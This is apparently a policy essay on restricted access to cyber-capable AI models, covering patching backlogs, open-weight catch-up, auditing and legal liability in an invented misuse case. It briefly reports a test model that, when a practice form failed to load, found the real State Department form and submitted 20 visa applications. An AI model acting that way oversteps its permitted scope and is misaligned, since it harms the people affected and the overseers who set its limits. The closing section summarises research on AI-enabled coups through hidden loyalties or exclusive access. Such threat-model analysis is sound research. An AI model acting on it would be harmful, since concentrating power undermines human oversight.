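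The US government rightly ended these people's clearances and system access when they left, but they kept their training, and a foreign state paid them to use it. A security team that loses access to a restricted model could likewise sell its experience to a new employer.

But the Raven operatives had years of practice doing the work themselves. A restricted model does much of the difficult work for its user, and a junior analyst who has relied on it for every exploit may be little more dangerous after losing access than before gaining it. An experienced researcher probably keeps more, because they can understand and reuse what the model has shown them. Model access may therefore leave people less capable than a career in an intelligence agency would, unless they can move to another model of similar strength.

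The table collects the forms of residual capability. In most of them, the provider is not the one who can end it.

| What the former user keeps | Documented case | What would end it | Who can do that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or installed weights | LLaMA leak, 2023 | Deletion of every copy | Everyone who holds one |
| Unpatched flaws and working exploits | EternalBlue, 2017 | A patch installed on the affected machines | Software maintainers and administrators |
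| Credentials and running agents | Cisco's former engineer, 2018 | Cancelling the credentials and stopping the tasks, or expiry dates set in advance | The owners of the systems |
| Models trained on the answers | Shanghai Jiao Tong University's project, 2024; much larger campaigns alleged by US agencies | Deletion of the student model and the training data | Whoever holds them |
| A licence or phase-out period | The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude, 2026 | A fixed end date | The parties to the contract, or a court |
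| Skills | Project Raven | Nothing directly; employment rules can limit who benefits | Legislators and employers, in part |

### Privateers and the Trenchant case

Governments have long had trouble with people who keep their equipment after their official work ends. Defense One's *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* compares the companies in the August 2026 hacking programme to privateers, many of whom became pirates when they lost their commissions. Its example, Captain Kidd, fits this pattern badly. An English court convicted him of piracy for ships he took in 1697 and 1698, while he still held royal commissions. He was accused of exceeding his authority, not of continuing after it had ended.

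The years after 1713 are a better example. When the War of the Spanish Succession ended, British privateers lost the commissions that had let them attack French and Spanish ships. Many sailors were left without a livelihood, and some former privateers, such as Benjamin Hornigold, turned to piracy from a base in the Bahamas. Britain eventually offered a pardon to pirates who surrendered and sent a new governor with warships to deal with the rest. Hornigold accepted the pardon and hunted other pirates for the governor.

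A privateer's commission made his attacks legal, but he and his backers owned the ship and guns, so he kept his fighting strength when the commission expired. An authorised cyber company that failed its annual re-evaluation would similarly keep its staff, its tools and what it had learned about its targets. The company would have more to lose than an unemployed sailor, including its other customers and its assets in the United States, though its individual employees might have less.

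The comparison works poorly for hosted access, because the provider keeps the most powerful equipment, the model itself. It works much better for a customer that has the weights installed.

Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its closest allies. He had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to Uren (2025). While he still had access at Trenchant, he took at least eight exploits or parts of exploits, which prosecutors said were meant only for the US government and its allies, as CyberScoop reported. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that claims to supply the Russian government.

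Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. In February 2026, a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison and the US Treasury sanctioned the broker. Prosecutors said he had sold the "incredibly powerful tools" for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. His lawyer said he could access all of Trenchant's products and had sold only those he thought "least likely to create harm", according to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts because it remains unclear which tools he sold. Trenchant put its loss at $35 million, according to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison* (2026).

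The Williams case is the closest historical parallel to what an admitted user could do. Williams had a legitimate job and a background that would have satisfied almost any vetting process. He copied finished exploits that worked without his employer's systems, so closing his accounts on the day he left would have been too late. The main difference is that Trenchant had a store of exploits ready to copy, whereas the user of a hosted model has to ask the model to make each one, and the provider normally keeps a record of the request for at least a few weeks.

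Prison and sanctions do not stop a buyer from using exploits it already has. The owner of a stolen exploit can stop that use by telling the software's maker about the flaw, so that the maker can issue a patch. But once customers install the patch, the exploit stops working for the owner too. A company or agency that still wants to use the exploit therefore has a reason to keep quiet, as the NSA did with EternalBlue until it lost control of the exploit.

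## What restricted access has achieved and whom it leaves out

Providers defend restriction mainly as a way to gain time for such patches before attackers have an equally capable tool. This works only if the restricted model is well ahead of anything attackers can use, defenders fix most of the dangerous flaws before attackers catch up, and nobody without approval gets access to the model.

Leaks have been limited so far. A small forum group used Mythos Preview for about two weeks in April, but nobody is publicly known to have stolen its weights. The distillation that US agencies allege mostly involved models anyone could buy. Mythos Preview's lead over other models was short, and repairs have gone slowly.

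### Flaws found, confirmed and patched

According to Anthropic, the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the project began. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with a public Claude model.

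Mozilla reported fixes as well as discoveries, but Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners found had been fixed. It said that publishing full details would put users at risk until patches were widely installed. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of the flaws, but a weak one for withholding the number of patches. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier complained that the company was just saying "trust us".

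Anthropic is more open about its own search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The company publishes counts of reports and patches on a public dashboard. Openwall (2026), which archives security mailing lists, preserves the May counts, and the latest version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
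|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed that 6,009 (94%) were real. The model's severity ratings were less reliable. By May, people had checked 1,752 flaws that it had rated high or critical. Of these, 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating.

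"Confirmed" also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. In November, it corrected some earlier totals that had included the same flaw more than once, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

The dashboard now includes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so anyone can check the details against it once Anthropic publishes them. This partly answers Schneier's complaint, though only for open-source software. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined the ledger and found several flaws that maintainers appeared to have patched before Anthropic reported them. Similarly, the startup AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before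 Anthropic reported it. These overlaps suggest that defenders could find some of the flaws on Anthropic's list without Mythos.

Public records also show a sharp rise in discoveries. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, counted serious flaws published by 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. The June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement. Some of the rise may come from people searching harder, and the count includes flaws found by any method.

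### The size of the lead

The most thorough outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats finding flaws separately from exploiting them. For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

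Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, but by Epoch's estimates it was ahead of its nearest rival, GPT-5.5, by about four months of normal progress. Many people thought the two models were equal, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. According to Epoch, Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

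Epoch could not determine how large the improvement in finding flaws was. No suitable test existed, and Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so partners may have found more flaws simply because they searched more. AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, a data-transfer library already checked with other AI tools by its maintainers, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

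Curl is a hard test because its maintainers had already removed most of what a scanner could find. Epoch concluded that the model's practical advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which helps when people have little time to check reports.

If Epoch is right, the restriction withheld the ability that would have helped attackers most, while defenders outside the programme could already do much of the searching with public models. This supports restricting the model, but it also means Anthropic cannot credit all the partners' discoveries to early access.

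Some security professionals doubted that the danger was so great. Isaac Evans, founder of the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance but said the alarmed response was "not substantiated by what we actually know", according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). An attacker still has to choose a target, get in and avoid detection. Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 had launched without a catastrophe, but OpenAI released it with safeguards, so its launch is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

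### When other developers came close

OpenAI seems to have matched Mythos in about a month. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that by mid-May, outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. This did little to shorten the defenders' lead, because OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber too.

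Attackers gain more from open-weight models, which no provider controls. In July, AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate for the newer GLM-5.3, based on Epoch's index.

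That same month, the British and American testing institutes jointly examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 still scored far below the top US models, with 32.2% overall against their average of 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Moonshot released a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. It performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, the restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network.

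About seven months after Glasswing launched, anyone could download a model roughly as strong as Mythos Preview. The comparison is not exact, because attacking a simulated network is a different task from finding unknown flaws in source code. But the timing fits well with Epoch's trend, which implies that an average leading model would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November.

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI already had such a model at the time, and Moonshot published the weights of its own a few weeks before the start of December, the earliest date in the forecast. The forecast was therefore slightly too slow for the first such models. It is still unclear whether "many" companies will have them by June 2027, since these tests cover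 only OpenAI and Moonshot.

The best closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead of downloadable ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had launched in June, failed every time. People admitted to the newest models therefore still have better tools than people using downloaded ones. Each new generation can also find flaws that the previous one missed, and defenders then have another few months to repair them.

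The time gained in 2026 was not enough to fix the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software. At the start of November, around the time Moonshot published its weights, Anthropic knew of patches for about one in eight of them. Partners repairing their own products may have done much better, but only a few have published figures.

### The patching bottleneck

Several groups have to act before users are protected from a flaw that a model finds in open-source software. One of six security firms reproduces the flaw, assesses its severity and writes a report, unless Anthropic sends the finding straight to the maintainers. The maintainers then have to understand the report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the new version.

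The model has made the search for flaws much faster, but people still do most of the later work. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and in November about 31,600 possible flaws had not been through outside review. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated bug reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

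In the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic's total of reports rose by 3,491 and its total of patches by 532:

- reports per day: 3,491 ÷ 164 ≈ 21
- patches per day: 532 ÷ 164 ≈ 3
- reported flaws without a known patch: from 1,499 to 4,458

Maintainers would have had to patch between six and seven times as fast to keep the backlog from growing. If Anthropic had stopped reporting in November, maintainers working at the same pace would need nearly four years to clear the backlog. Anthropic probably undercounts patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the unchecked reports describe no real flaw. But the backlog would have grown even if maintainers had issued twice as many patches as Anthropic counted.

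In May Anthropic gave a more hopeful estimate of two weeks, on average, to patch a serious flaw. By then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

Anthropic also expected many more patches before its disclosure deadline. By long-standing convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The 1,596 reports made by 22 May were all more than five months old at the November count. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in those reports, 967 of the reports would have had no known patch, though some of them were duplicates or mistakes.

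Once the deadline passes, publishing the details of a flaw warns users but also helps attackers find it. Keeping the details secret protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw, which gets easier as open-weight models improve. Slower reporting would ease the load on maintainers but wouldn't fix the flaws. Anthropic can at least have the most dangerous flaws checked and reported first, as it says it does, so reliable severity ratings are more useful than a longer list of flaws.

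Companies that own their code can repair it faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with a public model, Claude Opus 4.7. That is over three times the total number of open-source patches on the November dashboard. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to customers fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Paying maintainers, or sending them a tested patch with each report, would therefore probably protect more people than finding another thousand flaws.

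### Who goes without

Repairs to shared software such as Firefox also protect organisations outside the programmes, but they don't fix flaws in software those organisations wrote themselves. The organisations least likely to be admitted, such as small hospitals and local councils, are also often slow to install patches.

Access also differs between countries. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, but most countries have no member. Many governments and infrastructure operators in those countries use American software and receive its patches, but a government without access can't test its own systems against the model. Axios reported in May that governments were clamouring for these models to learn what attackers would soon be able to do. The order of 12 June showed that the US government could also take access away from foreign users who already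 had it.

Open-source maintainers have carried much of the burden. Anthropic produced reports with a model that most of them could not use, and they then had to deal with those reports, often unpaid. Their software becomes safer as a result, but Anthropic decides when the work arrives.

The harm to small security firms is commercial. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company in Glasswing, said that models such as Mythos Preview did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch. A small testing firm without such a model would struggle to match that on price or speed. There are no public figures on whether small firms have lost clients for this reason. OpenAI's programme, which took applications from the start, probably limited the harm.

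Choosing partners by how much damage an attack could do almost always favours large companies, because their software has the most users. This is defensible for code repair, but it is a poor reason to give one security vendor an advantage over another, since a small firm may test the security of hospitals and water utilities that the programmes have trouble reaching.

Independent researchers could no longer check the claims used to justify the restriction. Epoch had to read some scores off published charts and rely on statements from companies that Anthropic had chosen. Smaller AI developers were also at a disadvantage. When the White House previewed its unpublished review framework to selected companies, it generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to a Semafor report cited in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Developers that have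 seen the framework can prepare their next models for review without having to guess the rules, as their competitors must. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published.

After the open-weight release in November, anyone the programmes had excluded, whether a maintainer in Kenya or a ransomware gang, could download a model comparable to Mythos 5 on the institute's tests. To use it, an excluded defender still needs expensive hardware or a company that hosts the model, and must be willing to use Chinese software on sensitive code.

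### What the providers offer instead

Anthropic acknowledged in May that as many organisations as possible urgently needed stronger defences. The table lists the main ways Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to reach people outside the original group.

| Offer | What it provides | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million in usage credits | Pays for Glasswing participants' use of the model | Lowers the price but admits nobody new |
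| Claude Security | Scans customers' code with public models and suggests repairs | Started with enterprise customers only |
| Tools developed with Glasswing partners | Help public models search a large body of code and sort the results | Only qualifying customers' security teams can request them |
| Partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project | Helps maintainers process bug reports | Maintainers still have to design and release the patches |
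| Cyber Verification Program and Daybreak | Fewer blocked requests for vetted applicants | Small organisations may lack the staff or documents to qualify |
| General release of the Fable models | Gives the public most Mythos-class abilities | Classifiers still block the most sensitive cyber work |

The verification programmes are the most substantial of these, because they let outsiders apply for the withheld abilities. But applicants who wanted Anthropic's best model had to wait until October, when the Cyber Verification Program began to cover Mythos models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public about a month later. A small firm admitted in October therefore had only a few weeks with Mythos before attackers could download a model about as strong as the one Anthropic had restricted in June.

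Claude Security may have done more for ordinary companies. If public models were already good at finding flaws, as Epoch concluded, most organisations don't need Mythos to start fixing them. They need staff to act on the results, and neither credits nor access to a model can supply those staff.

### The pause on new general releases

People outside the verification programmes depend on general release for better models, and Anthropic has now paused it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The classifiers did not yet meet the standard he thought more capable models required. The pause had already delayed some launches, and the quoted passage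 gives no end date.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also announced that Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a separate delay of at least six weeks. Some news reports treat the two delays as one. Neither affects models that are already on sale, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) confirms this for the training delay. Customers can therefore continue to use Fable 5.2, and approved users can continue to use Mythos 5.2.

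In June Anthropic said it was working as quickly as it could towards a safe general release of Mythos-level abilities. The November pause shows how much that release depends on classifiers, which have to improve with each stronger model. The pause is also some evidence that the company will accept lost sales to avoid a release it considers unsafe.

It is unclear from the quoted passage whether approved users will receive new models during the pause. If they do, they will move further ahead of everyone else. Otherwise, the pause treats all customers alike, but defenders lose part of their lead over attackers. Anthropic has already given a few outside evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models, which is closer access than any customer has.

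The public can also turn to other companies. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If OpenAI and Google keep releasing models, Anthropic's pause mostly sets back Anthropic. Amodei wants legislation to pace the whole industry, which would leave unapproved defenders unable to get a stronger hosted model from another company.

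An American law would not bind Chinese developers of open-weight models, who have been four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If an industry-wide pause on general release lasted longer than that, attackers could download a model as capable as the best one most defenders were allowed to use.

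## Who answers for misuse

Vetting keeps most hostile people away from a restricted model, but an approved user can still use it to attack an innocent person. No such attack is publicly known, so the following case is invented.

A US security firm has Red Team Access to Anthropic's models for its commercial work and has joined the government's hacking programme. One of its analysts, working on an approved operation against a ransomware gang, comes to suspect that a small Portuguese web-hosting company is helping the gang. Nobody has approved an operation against the company. The analyst uses the restricted model to write an exploit for the company's server software and tests it on a copy in the firm's laboratory. He then breaks into the company's servers and wipes them, destroying the records of several hundred customers, including a medical clinic.

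### Who would know

| Who | What they could see | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The analyst's requests, normally for 30 days | The real target and the list of approved operations |
| The firm | His files and network traffic, if it records them | A reason to look, since his job is to attack systems |
| The programme's officials | The approved plan and whatever the firm reports | His requests and his traffic |
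| The hosting company | The damage and the address the attack came from | The attacker's name and any sign that a model was involved |

Red Team Access covers exploit development, so the analyst's requests would look like permitted work unless he typed the company's name. The provider could not read the requests later if the firm were exempt from data retention, and would never have received them if the model ran on government servers. The hosting company would probably trace the attack only as far as a rented machine.

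Someone would have to compare the requests or the network traffic with the list of approved targets to recognise the misuse. The firm could do this, but it would be investigating itself. Under the public rules, nobody outside the firm gets all these records, and part of the programme's workflow is classified.

A new reporting system might reveal some cases. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications.

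The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. The task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic before the company was blacklisted, is to build the reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists breaches, hacks and jailbreaks among the events the system should cover.

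It is unclear whether the duty covers misuse by a vetted customer. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as covering "rogue behavior" by companies' products, but the analyst's model did what he asked. A provider also can't report an attack it hasn't noticed.

### Who could stop it

The provider could have intervened only while the analyst was using the model. Once he had a working exploit, closing his account would not have disabled it.

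The firm had a better chance of stopping the analyst. Anthropic requires organisations with Red Team Access to limit outgoing network traffic, and a firm could do this by letting its systems connect only to addresses on an approved list. The analyst's exploit would still have worked in the laboratory, but it would not have reached Portugal. This only works if someone other than the analyst controls the list.

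Federal officials can refuse to approve an operation, but the analyst never asked for approval. The duty to stop an operation that exceeds its limits begins when the company discovers the problem, which may be after the data on the servers is gone.

A court could order the firm to stop if someone asked the court to. In the US, a victim can sue an unknown attacker and then demand records from internet companies to identify the attacker. Microsoft has used such suits against criminal networks, but the process takes far longer than wiping a server.

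### Who could be punished

The analyst faces the clearest risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers foreign computers whose use affects US commerce or communications, and intentionally damaging one can bring up to ten years in prison for a first offence. The Act's exception for government work protects only "lawfully authorized" activity, and nobody had authorised this attack.

His use of the model is less likely to be a computer crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a police officer who took money to search a database. It held that people do not break this part of the law by using their legitimate access for a bad purpose. The analyst was entitled to use the model, so his offence would be the break-in.

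He might claim that an official told him to do it. Most federal courts accept this defence only if the official actually had the power to authorise the act, and the August memorandum requires a company to have written approval from the programme's directors. He could still complicate the prosecution by asking for classified records to support his claim. A judge can allow summaries in place of the originals, but can dismiss the charges if the government refuses to release something the judge considers essential.

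The Justice Department would also have a conflict of interest. It appoints one of the programme's two directors and would decide whether to bring a case that might embarrass the programme. Portuguese prosecutors have no such conflict but would need evidence from the United States, and probably the analyst himself.

The firm could lose its place in the programme, its bond if it had posted one, and its access to the model. It could also face prosecution, since US law can hold a company criminally liable for what an employee does within his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The analyst thought he was helping with the firm's work, so his actions might well meet that condition.

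The provider would probably not be liable. Its terms make users responsible for having permission, and the computer-crime statute doesn't allow civil claims under that statute for negligent software design. A victim could still sue for negligence under state law, and would have a better chance if the provider had flagged the account and done nothing.

### Whether the United States would be responsible

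International law has separate rules on when a private person's act counts as a state's. The usual source for these rules is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of their content as binding custom.

Article 5 covers people or companies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Article 8 covers people who are in fact acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

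The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this support did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' own abuses. It would have been responsible only if it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

Small changes in the analyst's story change the result:

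| What happened | Article 5, with Article 7 | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| He damaged the servers during the approved operation, because the gang rented space on them | Probably the United States' act, even if he exceeded the approval | Probably, since the damage was part of an operation it directed |
| He chose the company himself, using the programme's tools | Arguable; it depends on whether he was still acting in an official capacity | Probably not |
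| An official privately told him to attack it | Probably | Yes, if Portugal could prove the instruction |
| A competitor of the hosting company paid him | No | No |

Lawyers could dispute whether a presidential memorandum and a contract count as empowerment by law under Article 5. But the White House memorandum describes operations as "exclusively conducted on behalf of" the government, which makes a connection hard to deny. The same wording helps protect companies from prosecution at home. If US officials disowned the analyst, they would confirm that he had no legal protection, and the United States might still be responsible for his actions under Article 7.

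Portugal would also have to show that the attack broke an international obligation, and governments disagree about when a cyber operation does. France considers that an intrusion into its computer systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain does not accept a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations. Portugal would have a stronger case if the attack destroyed data than if it only copied it.

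### Who could compensate the victim

A victim can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if its losses reach $5,000 in a year. The hosting company could easily meet that threshold, but it would first have to identify whom to sue.

WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, shows that such a claim can succeed. WhatsApp sued in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the foreign governments it worked for, and an appeals court rejected this in 2021. In 2025 a jury awarded about $444,000 for WhatsApp's losses and $167 million as punishment, which the judge later cut to about $4 million. But WhatsApp had records from its own servers and a parent company, Meta, that could pay for nearly six years of litigation.

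A firm working for the US government has defences that NSO lacked. A 1940 Supreme Court decision protects contractors when they carry out work that the government validly authorised. In 2016 the court said this protection does not cover a contractor that breaks both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. The firm would therefore probably lose the protection if the attack was outside the approved operation.

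The government could still ask the court to dismiss the case because it would reveal state secrets. In 2010 an appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a suit on those grounds, even though the defendant was a private company. Men who said they had been tortured had accused Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, of arranging flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners.

Suing the United States itself would be harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue over wrongs by federal employees, does not cover independent contractors or injuries suffered abroad. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the exclusion for injuries abroad applies even when officials made the decisions in the United States. The memorandum also disclaims any enforceable rights against the government.

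Portugal could demand payment on the company's behalf. The United States has sometimes paid in such cases without accepting liability. After its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured and later $28 million for the building. Those payments followed intense diplomatic pressure over three deaths, and a small hosting company could not count on similar pressure on its behalf.

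### Congress and the inspectors

The programme's legal basis affects how much Congress learns. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive military cyber operations. Covert intelligence operations need a written presidential finding, which goes to the intelligence committees. Traditional law enforcement activities are exempt from the covert-action rules, and the memorandum presents the programme as law enforcement. Congress could therefore hear less about a private company's attack than about a similar one by the military.

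The inspectors general of the Justice and Homeland Security departments can examine the programme and demand records from contractors. They are better placed than a court to compare the approved targets with what the firm did, because they can act without a complaint from a victim. But the head of each department can stop an inspection that involves certain sensitive matters, provided Congress is told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. He kept the ones at these two departments, but any inspector might now hesitate to report findings that would embarrass the White House.

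### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. The accord's text, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports almost in full, covers cyber risks and models that break into systems in unintended ways, but does not mention checks on approved customers.

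The companies have since agreed to appoint the auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies' minimum standards for their controls are not due until 31 January, so an auditor could start work a month before the standards exist.

Such an auditor would probably not have caught the analyst. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, and Anthropic's controls could have worked as intended and still let his requests through, because they looked like permitted work. Random checks would not help much either. If the auditor examined 100 of a provider's 2,000 admitted organisations, the chance of including the analyst's firm would be 5%. An auditor could be more useful after the attack, by checking whether the provider had missed a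 warning.

How much to trust such a finding depends on what the auditor was allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, which matches current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends the first level for leading AI developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

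At the first level, the provider might only tell the auditor that its reviewers had handled every flag on the firm's account. At the second, the auditor might interview the reviewers and read the records. The accord, as reported, does not require a particular level.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from choosing whichever auditor will give a favourable verdict, and observe a waiting period before moving to or from an AI company. A separate body could accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, as a US board already oversees the auditors of listed companies. These protections matter because each AI company hires its own auditor under the accord. Even a thorough audit of a provider would not reveal what the firm or the government had on record.

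### The independence of the US testing centre

A government body could check the auditors' work, but the obvious candidate, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in a weak position. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to two anonymous former officials cited in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

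The administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to an earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

Cairncross has publicly defended the private hacking programme and will receive its status reports. If the centre's staff found that a model used by an authorised company had weak safeguards, they would be reporting it to one of the programme's main supporters. He might want to know, but outsiders would have little reason to assume he would publish the finding.

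Some people argue that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. It has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also has no permanent director and no longer publishes its research. If it were well funded, it might test models better inside the White House than it does now. But it would be a credible check on the government only if it published its findings, or at least sent them to Congress, without needing White House approval. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the accord.

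### When the people in charge misuse access

The analyst is a junior employee whose managers could report him. If the head of the firm, an AI company's executive or a senior official were misusing the model, that person might also control the logs and choose the investigators.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider an extreme version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed others, such as soldiers and civil servants, to cooperate, and coups can fail when enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check by doing much of the work of those who might refuse.

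It identifies three ways this could happen. A leader could openly build AI systems loyal only to them, someone could hide a secret loyalty in widely used systems, or a small group could have exclusive access to AI abilities far beyond everyone else's, which it could use for hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. The danger grows if AI speeds up AI research and one developer pulls well ahead.

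A controlled access programme can reduce this risk by giving outside organisations a model that only the developer's staff would otherwise have. But it can increase the risk if officials help choose those organisations in secret and the government also runs copies that the provider can't monitor, because the model's strongest abilities could then be concentrated among the government and its allies. No public evidence suggests that anyone in the US government or at an AI company is planning this.

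The report recommends forbidding help with a coup in contracts and model training, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and sharing the most powerful abilities with several independent institutions. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and build technical expertise in the legislature.

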